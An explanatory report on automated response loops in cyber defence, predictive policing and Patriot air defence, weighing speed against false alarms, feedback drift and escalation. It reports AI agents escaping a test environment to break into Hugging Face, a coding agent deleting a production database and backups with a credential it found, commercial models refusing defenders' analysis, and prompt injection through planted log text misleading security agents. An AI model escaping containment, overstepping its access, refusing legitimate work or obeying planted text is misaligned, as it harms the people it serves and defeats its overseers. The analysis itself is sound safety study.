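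An agent can usefully contain an attack without meeting the high standard of complete repair. But none of these tests measured how often an agent cuts off innocent people on a working network, which a customer would need to know to decide whether Blackpoint's two minutes are worth having.

### The case for acting without approval

The case for automation depends on three claims: attacks move faster than people can approve responses, early containment limits the damage, and the software's verdicts are good enough to act on.

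An attack in July 2026 partly supports the claim about speed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or at least 150 an hour on average. A person approving a separate response to each action would have had at most 24 seconds per action, day and night. A script on the compromised machines fetched new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

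Defenders do not have to answer every action, however, because cutting off a machine or cancelling a set of credentials stops many actions at once. OpenAI reports that its agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. Given a clear warning, a person could have approved a shutdown well within that time, but the attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its repairs an alerting system that can reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This shortens the wait before a person hears of an attack, a wait that can be much longer than the time needed to approve a response.

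Understanding the attack also took time. Commercial language models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, rather than the days it says such work would normally take.

At OpenAI, staff reviewed an early warning in time to act on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment, and responders traced it to an ongoing security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A rule that halted any test caught scanning would have stopped it that day, but faster approval would have made no difference because nobody thought a response was needed.

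The benefit of early containment depends on how the damage grows. If an attacker copies a whole mailbox in the first three minutes, suspending the account after five can't protect the mail, although it can still prevent forged invoices. Delay does more harm if the attacker spreads from machine to machine. If the number of compromised machines doubles every 20 minutes, one becomes eight after an hour and 512 after three. Responding after one hour instead of three prevents 504 compromises, and responding after two minutes prevents only about seven more. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding long waits, which a firm could also do by paying someone to be on duty at night.

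The Illinois break-in fits this pattern. The server made 1,069 login attempts on outside machines. If these were evenly spaced, cutting the server off two minutes after the first alert would have limited them to about 20, and cutting it off after half an hour, to about 160.

Early containment can also be incomplete. If an attacker controls three accounts and the software suspends one within 21 seconds, the attacker learns that someone has noticed and still has the other two. This is a serious concern because the models tested in *SecRespond* mostly found what the alerts had already revealed.

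A verdict justifies a response if it meets the action threshold for that response. Suppose a firm gets 210 impossible-traveler alerts a week, and one of them is a real account theft. An agent that recognises 95% of real thefts and wrongly condemns 2% of harmless cases would suspend about one stolen account and four innocent users' accounts a week, so more than 80% of its suspensions would be mistakes. If the help desk can restore each account in 15 minutes, innocent users would lose about an hour a week in total, which is a small loss for stopping nearly every theft. The same verdicts would not justify wiping laptops, because about four innocent users would lose their files every week.

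Automation also has to be compared with what people would do in its place, since tired analysts make mistakes too. Overall, the evidence supports automated responses that affect few people and that staff can quickly undo, especially when nobody is on duty. It does not yet support letting an agent rebuild servers or delete data by itself.

### How automated responses go wrong

An attacker can turn an automated response against its owner. Anyone who learns which behaviour triggers a block can imitate it in someone else's name, so that the software locks out employees, customers or a supplier. This causes an outage without a break-in. A list of addresses that the software must not block helps, but an attacker who discovers the list will prefer to work from an address on it. Asking for more proof, such as a second login check, is harder to exploit than a complete block because an innocent user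 can pass the check and carry on.

Attackers can also mislead agents by planting text in logs, emails and file names, which a language model may treat as instructions or as genuine evidence. For example, a message claiming that a login is part of an approved test might lead an agent to close the case. *PocketAgents* limits the damage by letting each agent request only the actions on its list, but a misled agent could still wrongly judge a threat harmless, which requires no action. In the system by Huynh and colleagues, a misled adviser could in turn mislead the administrator who reads its summary before approving a medium-severity response. The administrator is more likely to notice the error if the original log is shown next to the summary.

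A detector retrained on an agent's verdicts can learn to ignore real attacks. Suppose 20 attacks a month would set off a certain type of alert, and the agent mistakes 30% of the attacks it reviews for harmless activity and closes those alerts. The team retrains the detector on these verdicts every month, and it learns to ignore similar attacks. In the second month only 14 attacks raise alerts, in the third about ten, and after six rounds of retraining about two. The monthly reports would look excellent throughout, with fewer alerts and no increase in known attacks. Real detectors seldom learn the agent's mistakes this completely, but the error still grows if nobody corrects the labels.

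Successful containment can cause the same drift. Suspending the sales manager's account a few minutes earlier might have stopped the attacker from creating the forwarding rule, which was the best evidence of a theft. If an analyst then closed the case as unproven and the training software counted it as harmless, the detector would learn to treat similar activity as harmless. Teams can avoid this by labelling such cases as unknown and leaving them out of the training data. They can also run a saved set of confirmed attacks through the detector after each retraining to check whether it still catches them.

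People can cause drift even in systems that don't use machine learning. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts, which creates blind spots that skilled attackers can use. For machine-learning systems, they recommend training on earlier alerts, testing on later ones and reporting how far performance declines over time. A test that mixes old and new alerts at random can hide the decline.

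An automated system can also repeat one faulty action everywhere. The best-known outage of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a defective configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, which watches for attacks. The sensor works deep inside the operating system, so when it misread the file, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

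The CrowdStrike update changed the company's detection software, so it belongs to the adjustment stage of the loop and was not a response decision. No system had classified those 8.5 million computers as under attack, and nobody had chosen to shut them down, so the outage is not evidence of how often automated verdicts are wrong. It does show what can happen when one change reaches millions of computers and is hard to reverse. A mistaken order to isolate machines could spread just as quickly through the same kind of channel.

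A single agent can also have too much access. *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the product chief of the security company Mondoo, recounts an accident at a firm called PocketOS in April 2026. An AI coding agent working on a test system deleted the production database and several backups in nine seconds. It had instructions to avoid destructive actions, but it had found a credential that allowed the deletion. Although this was not a security response either, a response agent with the same credential could do the same damage. Whoever grants an agent such access cannot rely on written instructions to limit its use.

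### Rate limits, expiry and staged rollout

Blocks can trigger further blocks, just as isolating one server can lead to more isolations. If each block causes an average of 1.2 new alerts that trigger blocks, the number of blocks per round grows about sixfold after ten rounds (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A system that began with 100 blocks would by then have made more than 3,200 in total, even if the attack had ended after the initial 100.

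A rate limit stops the growth. If the software can make at most 200 blocks an hour and each round takes an hour, it reaches the limit in the fourth further round. Each hour's 200 blocks then cause 240 alerts, and the software passes the extra 40 to a person, but it keeps making 200 blocks an hour until somebody intervenes. To end the cycle, the team has to reduce the number of further blocks that each block causes. If the software can trace a quarter of the new alerts to its own blocks and send those to a person instead of acting on them, each block leads to only 0.9 more, and the blocking gradually dies away.

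Limiting how many people automated actions can affect works better than limiting the number of actions, since isolating one server may affect more people than suspending 100 accounts. For example, the software might need approval before cutting off more than 1% of employees within an hour. An attacker can still use up this allowance by triggering responses to decoy attacks, so the team should reserve part of it for its most important systems. A fast-spreading worm may also require more isolations than any sensible limit permits, so someone on call has to be able to raise the limit quickly.

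When blocks expire, mistaken ones end without anyone having to find them. At 200 blocks an hour, a system whose blocks last 24 hours never has more than 4,800 in force. If its blocks never expired, it would have 144,000 after 30 days, far more than anyone could review, and a full blocklist can make new blocks fail. The system by Huynh and colleagues puts time limits on its firewall rules partly for this reason. However, a patient attacker can wait for a block to end. Making each repeat block longer deals with some of these attackers, while a user blocked once by mistake still gets access back the next day.

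A staged rollout tests a change on a few machines before it reaches the rest. A new response rule can start in an observation mode, in which the software records what it would have done but takes no action. Alibaba Cloud's console offers a monitoring mode for some of its address controls. The team can use these records to see how many people the rule would have cut off, but not what new alerts real blocks would provoke. The team therefore has to let the rule act on a small group next.

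TechRadar's contributor recommends that each plan for an automated repair include instructions for reversing it, a scan to confirm that the weakness is gone, and a health check on the affected service. The health check would matter most in a case like CrowdStrike's, because a computer that keeps crashing stops reporting. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited for them to report back, it would probably have crashed only about 85,000. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

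Staging delays protection as well as the spread of mistakes. If 1% of machines receive a new defence at once, another 9% after an hour and the rest after two hours, the average machine waits nearly two hours. An attacker who is already spreading through the network can do a lot of damage in that time. A team can reasonably use shorter stages for a change that affects only a few services and can be undone remotely, such as blocking one hostile address. A file that could stop a computer from starting should go through every stage, even during an attack, because the team may be unable to repair the affected machines remotely.

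## Police systems that learn from their own deployments

A detector retrained on its own verdicts can learn to ignore attacks. Patrol software, by contrast, may learn where the police have been instead of where crime happens, because officers record more offences wherever it sends them, and those records help determine where it sends them next.

### What the police in Pudong ordered

In June 2026 the police in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a "digital police early-warning and control system", software that would plan patrols and track the handling of incidents. The tender document, 上海市公安局浦东分局's *警务数字化预警管控系统招标文件* (2026), sets a budget of 16.5 million yuan (a little over $2 million) and a deadline of seven months after the contract is signed. Bids were due on 20 July.

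The technical requirements, 浦东分局's *警务数字化预警管控系统招标需求*, list 127 functions. The software would mark patrol points on a map and rate each one as high, medium or low risk. For each point, officers could see predicted incidents, recent trends and past incidents nearby. Other models would warn of recurring disputes, threats, missing people with mental disorders, and incidents involving knives, petrol or explosives.

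Another model would recommend patrol routes, which users could edit, save or replace with their own. During a patrol, the software would compare officers' positions and stops with the planned route and check whether they had reported in at mandatory points. It would also send alerts when a car left its area, officers stayed in one place too long, or a radio or body camera went offline. As in the earlier satellite-navigation example, officers' freedom to use their own judgement would depend on how supervisors used the comparisons.

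The software would also manage incidents that people have reported. It would use artificial intelligence to tag each incident and automatically send it to a unit. An officer would sign for the case, then report back, return it, or pass it to a superior. A supervisor could then evaluate the report and reopen the case if the result fell short. A related module for police orders marks each report as a pass or a fail.

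The police call this process a "closed loop" (闭环, *bihuan*). In the requirements, the phrase mostly means that someone has reported back on each case, not that the result changes later decisions. The patrol models come closer to using results in later decisions, because users could have them recalculated daily or weekly. Their listed settings cover types of incident, types of place and times of day, but not where officers were patrolling when they made the records.

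A tender doesn't show whether the system a buyer ordered works. The performance targets in 浦东分局's requirements cover the number of users, response times and uptime, which must be at least 98%, allowing about a week of downtime a year. None covers prediction accuracy, so a supplier could meet them all with a model that did no better than last month's map.

Earlier Chinese systems give some reason for caution. Yang and Zhao (2024), in *The Functional Positioning, Operational Dilemma and Optimization Path of Intelligence Work*, reviewed police reforms that combine intelligence, command and action, and found poor workflows, poor platforms and privacy risks. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *基于大模型的公安智能预警系统研究与应用*, claim that their warning system, built on a large AI model, is faster, more accurate and easier to interpret than traditional methods. But Zhang works for Huawei and Cai for Guangdong's police,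 so an independent test would be more convincing.

### How records steer the next patrol

PredPol, a US program that became the best-known example of predictive policing, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of incidents in area *r* at time *t*:

*λ*ᵣ(*t*) = *μ*ᵣ + ∑ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

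Here *μ*ᵣ is the area's usual rate, and the sum covers earlier incidents there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident leads to *θ* further ones on average, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. If *θ* is 0.3 and *ω* is 0.1 a day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.03 a day at first, and the increase halves about every week.

The comparison with earthquakes does not hold for data collection. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Many offences, by contrast, are recorded only if a police officer happens to be there.

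Ensign and colleagues isolate the problem by considering two areas with the same amount of crime. Suppose the first area starts with six recorded incidents and the second with four, and an officer has a 20% chance of finding an offence on each visit to either area. New records come only from these visits.

If the officer always goes to the area with more records, the first area gets every visit. After 100 visits, the first area has about 26 records and the second still has four. The second area could become far more dangerous without any change in the software's records.

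Choosing the area at random, in proportion to its records, preserves the 60–40 split on average, even though the areas are identical. On average, 100 visits produce 12 new records in the first area and eight in the second, bringing the totals to 18 and 12. The data then seem to confirm the original forecast.

Any single run will drift away from this average. Ensign and colleagues show that the first area's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(6, 4), whose shape depends only on the starting records. The second area has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of the visits, and the first has a one in six chance of getting more than three-quarters. The split has only about a one in five chance of settling within five percentage points of equal. A longer history in the same proportions makes matters worse, since a first area that starts with 60 records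 to the second's 40 will almost certainly keep between 50% and 69% of the visits.

If crime differs even slightly between the areas, all the visits eventually go to the one with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove this for a case where the chance of finding an offence is 10% in one area and 11% in the other. But this can take a very long time. Starting from five records each, it would take about 6,700 visits on average for the second area to reach a 60% share, or more than 18 years at one visit a day. If the chances were 10% and 20%, about 2,400 visits would give the second area 90% of the patrols, although it has only 67% of the crime. Runaway growth is therefore mainly a danger where crime rates differ substantially, while similar areas are more likely to be stuck with a split of patrols that arose by chance from their early records.

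### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some records from the areas officers visit most. When an officer finds an offence in one of two areas, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits.

In the example, the first area gets 60% of the visits and the software keeps 40% of its new records. The second gets 40% of the visits and the software keeps 60% of its records. Of the 12 and eight offences found in 100 visits, it therefore keeps 4.8 from each area on average. If *s* is the first area's share of visits and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the chances of finding an offence, the expected numbers of records kept per visit are

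*s*(1 − *s*)*λ*₁ and (1 − *s*)*sλ*₂

The shares cancel out, so the ratio of new records depends only on crime. After 1,000 visits, the first area's share would fall from 60% to about 51%.

A program could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of visits. The 12 offences would count as 20 (12 / 0.6), and the eight would also count as 20 (8 / 0.4). But a single record from an area with 1% of the visits would count as 100, so forecasts for rarely visited areas would be very erratic.

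Both methods assume that an officer is equally likely to find a given offence in either area. Suppose crime is equal in both, but officers search twice as many people per visit in the first area and so find twice as many offences. The corrected software would send two-thirds of the patrols there, because it adjusts for where officers go but not for how many people they search. Every area also needs some visits, since no formula can estimate crime in an area where nobody looks. Randomised patrols, which airport police use to be unpredictable, would also provide these visits.

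### Calls from the public and deterrence

Many police records start with a call from a victim or witness, regardless of where patrols are. Ensign and colleagues include these calls in a later version of their model and find that the calls weaken the feedback but don't remove it. The table shows the results of their formula for two areas where residents report crime equally well but one area has twice as much crime as the other. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 67% of them to the area with more crime.

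| Weight of public reports in the data | Worse area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 67% |

Giving public reports a modest weight therefore prevents the most extreme outcome, and giving them equal weight removes most of the error. This is reassuring for Pudong, where many of the incidents in the data are calls to the police emergency number, 110, but less so for drug possession, which seldom has a victim to report it. Ensign and colleagues describe a simulation in which Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's method to drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. That simulation is close to the worst case, so it is weak evidence about burglary.

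Calls are also biased, because some people are less willing to call and officers don't record every complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police were likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents. Racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. Software that relies only on calls therefore gives less protection to people who don't report crime because they distrust the police. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other, the software will send the first area twice as many patrols.

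*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing crime reports across similar neighbourhoods, which may reveal some of these gaps. An unusual pattern in one area is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much crime went unreported.

Patrols may also deter crime, which would reduce recorded crime in the places they visit. Whether this outweighs the extra offences officers find depends on the type of crime. The table below gives a hypothetical example in which regular patrols prevent a quarter of offences of both types, and officers record offences that residents have not reported.

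| | Burglary | Drug possession |
|---|---|---|
| Offences without patrols | 100 | 100 |
| Share that residents report | 40% | 2% |
| Records without patrols | 40 | 2 |
| Offences with patrols | 75 | 75 |
| Further share that patrols find | 4% | 22% |
| Records with patrols | 33 | 18 |

Recorded burglaries fall when burglary falls, so the feedback is stabilising. Recorded drug offences rise ninefold while actual drug offences fall by a quarter, so software that used these records would send more patrols to a place that was improving. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) avoided much of this problem by predicting only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby.

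Deterrence also makes predictions hard to check. If the software predicts a burglary but none happens after a patrol arrives, the patrol may have prevented it or the prediction may have been wrong. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that simulated patrols in Baltimore were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. But the simulation ignored any effect of patrols on crime and treated recorded crime as all crime, so it cannot show whether concentrating the patrols helped. Answering that question requires a field trial that randomly selects which of the predicted places get a patrol.

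### Trials and audits of predictive policing

Mohler and colleagues tested the method behind PredPol in a Los Angeles trial published in 2015. Each day, they randomly chose whether officers in three police divisions received a map from the software or from a crime analyst. Patrols that followed the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the software chose better places than the analysts. However, several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, so independent trials carry more weight.

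In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organisation RAND compared three police districts that used crime forecasts in 2012 with three that did not, and found no statistically significant difference in property crime. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. In Philadelphia, a trial across 20 districts found about 31% less property crime when marked cars patrolled the predicted blocks, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

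Few crimes happen in any one small area, which makes the effect of patrols hard to measure. If blocks with patrols had 28 burglaries and similar blocks without them had 40, the patrolled blocks would have 30% fewer, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The Pittsburgh trial, which ran for a year and concentrated on violent crime, found a statistically significant fall of about 25% in the places that received extra patrols. Together, these trials suggest that patrols in well-chosen places can reduce crime, but they are much weaker evidence that choosing those places requires complicated software.

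The trials provide less evidence about fairness. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* cites an earlier study that found no significant difference in arrest rates by racial and ethnic group between areas under algorithmic policing and control areas. This is evidence that the software did not add to any existing bias, but policing in both sets of areas could already have been biased, since they had the same police force and history.

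Audits of everyday use were harsher. In 2019 the Los Angeles police department's inspector general could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because the data were unreliable. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. That success rate, below 0.5%, could still be better than chance, because crime is rare in any one block during any one shift. If blocks chosen at random had a rate of 0.1%, the software's rate would be about four times as high. Even so, officers would have to make more than 200 visits for each crime they might prevent, which may be a poor use of their time.

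The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Interest in predicting crime continued elsewhere. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 police forces in the UK had used software to predict where crime would happen, and 11 had used it to predict who would commit it. That August, the British government announced £4 million for early work on a crime-prediction map of England and Wales, which it wants to have running by 2030. The Pudong tender shows that Chinese police were still investing in crime prediction in 2026.

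### From places to people

Predictions about people can do more harm than predictions about places, because a person remains under suspicion wherever they go. In 2013 the Chicago police listed the 426 people a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. RAND researchers found in 2016 that being on the list did not reduce people's risk of becoming victims but made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects. A later model that counted those arrests as evidence of danger would seem to confirm the list.

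The Pudong requirements also include files that combine suspects' travel, activities and recent images, and a search that checks whether members of a group have gathered or visited sensitive places. It is unclear from the document how officers would use these functions, but a police force in another part of China has used similar ones to select people for detention.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system used in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used with it and analysed the code with a security company's help. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, lists 36 types of people the app told officials to pay special attention to. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm",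 and having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on a phone.

When the platform flagged someone, the app assigned an official to find the person, ask a set of questions, sometimes search the person's phone, record the answers and state whether the case needed further investigation. The app also scored officials on how well they completed these tasks. An official who cleared someone could expect trouble if that person later committed an attack, but recommending an investigation carried little risk. The code shows what officials had to enter, but not how the central system chose most of the people it flagged.

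In 2019 journalists published evidence of the consequences in leaked documents known as the China Cables. According to one police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and concluded that most had been detained for lawful behaviour.

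The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022, drawing on official documents and 40 interviews. It described a large surveillance system that helped officials select people for detention, often for ordinary religious or personal conduct. It concluded that detention in the training centres was arbitrary and discriminatory and might amount to crimes against humanity. The interviewees were few and most had left China, but their accounts agreed in many respects with the laws and official records the office examined.

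The Chinese government rejects these findings and has called the China Cables a fabrication and the UN assessment a product of disinformation by anti-China forces. It says the centres were schools that taught job skills and turned people away from extremism, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It also says that using cameras and data to prevent crime is normal in many countries and that its measures do not target any ethnic group. It points out that Xinjiang, where attacks had killed many people, has had no terrorist attack since December 2016.

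The security campaign may have helped prevent attacks, but the absence of attacks does not show that the platform identified the right people. Suppose 1,000 adults in a population of 10 million would ever take part in an attack. Even a system that flagged 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else would flag about 100,900 people, of whom 900, or fewer than one in 100, would be dangerous. Being flagged might justify a closer look at existing evidence, but it falls far short of the action threshold for detaining someone for months, which cannot be undone. Using lawful religious practice as a sign of danger would be wrong even if the predictions were more accurate.

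Feedback can make such a system produce more and more suspects. If officials treat a detainee's relatives and contacts as suspects, each detention adds people who have done nothing themselves. The number of suspects keeps growing as long as each one leads to more than one new suspect on average, even if nobody in the region is planning an attack.

### What a closed case measures

A closed case may mean that a threat has gone, or only that an officer completed a form on time. The Pudong requirements make it much easier to count forms completed on time than threats removed. They call for statistics on overdue cases and rankings of officers by the number of tasks they handle, homes they visit and disputes they mediate. They would also let officers sign for cases in batches and let users close repeat incidents directly.

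Closing repeat calls makes sense when five people report the same fight, but it is dangerous when one person calls about a violent partner for the third time in a month, because the repeated calls are the best evidence that the earlier responses failed. Suppose one station closes 98% of its domestic violence cases on time and 30% of the victims call again within a month, while another closes 85% on time and 12% call again. Ranking the stations by punctuality would favour the first, although the second probably protects people better.

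Repeat calls are also an imperfect measure, because victims may stop calling if they lose faith in the police. A target for fewer calls could make this worse. The requirements from 浦东分局 include scores for police stations that compare the number of incidents with a baseline and account for population. A station can improve its score by preventing disputes, but also by discouraging people from reporting them or by recording them under another heading. The patrol models would then count the missing reports as a fall in crime.

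Police forces have had this problem without any prediction software. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales were failing to record about 19% of the crimes that people reported to them. They blamed much of the under-recording on poor supervision and heavy workloads, but also found that pressure to meet targets had distorted the records in some forces.

Supervisors can reopen a Pudong case, which is a useful safeguard if they have evidence from outside the officer's report. If they see only the report, they can check whether it is complete, but not whether the neighbours are still fighting. The requirements also let users delete the record of how officers handled a case. This may be necessary to correct mistakes, but the statistics would be more trustworthy if they included the number of deletions.

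A small random check would reveal much more than a completion rate. If a station closes 5,000 cases a month, staff from another unit could call 200 of the people involved, chosen at random, and ask whether the problem had stopped. If 30 said no, probably between 10% and 20% of all the closed cases, or 500 to 1,000, would be unresolved. Some people would not answer, and others might be afraid to complain about the police to another police unit, so an independent body would get more honest replies. In Xinjiang, where the person at the centre of the case was often in detention, a call from another police unit would have been of little use.

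## Automated air defence and escalation between states

An air defence crew cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. Because the crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, armies automate much of the work. Some researchers fear that when rival states both do so, a false alarm could start a war before either government understands what is happening.

### From radar track to launch

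The US-built Patriot system, which many armies use against aircraft and missiles, tracks an object by radar, continually estimating its position, speed and direction. Software classifies the object by how it flies. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. They add what they know from other sources, apply the rules of engagement (the orders on when they may fire) and decide whether to fire. After launch, the interceptor follows its target with its own radar.

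Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who fails to act because they are distracted or unsure therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. The operator can still abort a missile in flight.

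Suppose a ballistic missile travels at 1.5 km a second and the radar detects it 90 km away. It will land in 60 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify it and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, the crew has 25 seconds left to decide whether to fire. An operator who takes 20 seconds per decision can approve one launch in that time, but not three if three missiles arrive together. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take six minutes to cover the same distance, so the crew would have time to ask headquarters whose it is.

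Hawley accepts automation against ballistic missiles for this reason, but not against ordinary aircraft. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers. When the Army first deployed it in the 1980s, the official guidance was against using the automatic mode.

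Interception is also a much smaller step than the responses that might follow it.

| Response | What the defender needs to know | Time usually available | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept the missile | The object is hostile and threatens something worth defending | Seconds to minutes | A wasted interceptor, or a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Strike the launcher | Also where the missile came from, and that the launcher is still there | Minutes to hours | Deaths on the ground, often in another country |
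| Retaliate against a state | Also that its government ordered or allowed the attack | Hours to weeks, if the defender's forces can survive | Possibly a war |

Radar can provide most of the information needed to intercept an attack, but it cannot show who ordered the attack or why. Automating interception is therefore no reason to automate retaliation, although a state could connect the two.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

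In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when an icon on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide. It fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed. The target was a Tornado descending to land. It had matched the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq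 was known to have.

The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely on its own, not that a computer chose to fire. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile but does not name the operating mode.

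The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US inquiry, summarised in the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British finding is more useful because some transponder failures are inevitable.

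After this loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any missile was fired. Hawley describes how this precaution failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted location, but its radar picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and it destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

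The detail about the order comes from Hawley. The Washington Post reported in December 2004, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The two explanations are compatible. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, so the officer needed to know which mode every battery was in, and either did not know or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgement Hawley considers hindsight.

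Between the two losses, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery's radar was tracking the aircraft and that the pilot responded with a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the battery but injured no one. A former Pentagon testing director told the newspaper that the pilot may have thought the battery was Iraqi. Each side's defensive step looked like an attack to the other, although both belonged to the same armed forces.

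### Why the errors were likely, and what the inquiries recommended

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the threat the Army had sent it to counter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot units mistakenly engaged two of these aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That error rate is very low, but the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. This is the base-rate problem described earlier, with aircraft in place of harmless network events.

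The Army knew about some of the weaknesses. According to Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the software nor taught crews about the problem. An Army board concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley had warned of this in 1992 and so has some stake in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised how much crews had learned to trust the system.

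Some recommendations would give crews better information. The Defense Science Board wanted better links between radars, safe return corridors for aircraft and a repair to the encrypted IFF system. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted a test of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Other recommendations would give crews more control. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) urged units to operate Patriot manually, and the Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement, supported by new displays, software and training.

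Controls on firing can also be too strict. After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and only luck prevented this from mattering. Requiring a second radar to confirm a ballistic track before launch would be less restrictive. It would probably have exposed the false track that led to the F/A-18 loss, while delaying launch by a few seconds. By 2017, the Army had added checks and changed its training, but according to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

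### When people make the mistake

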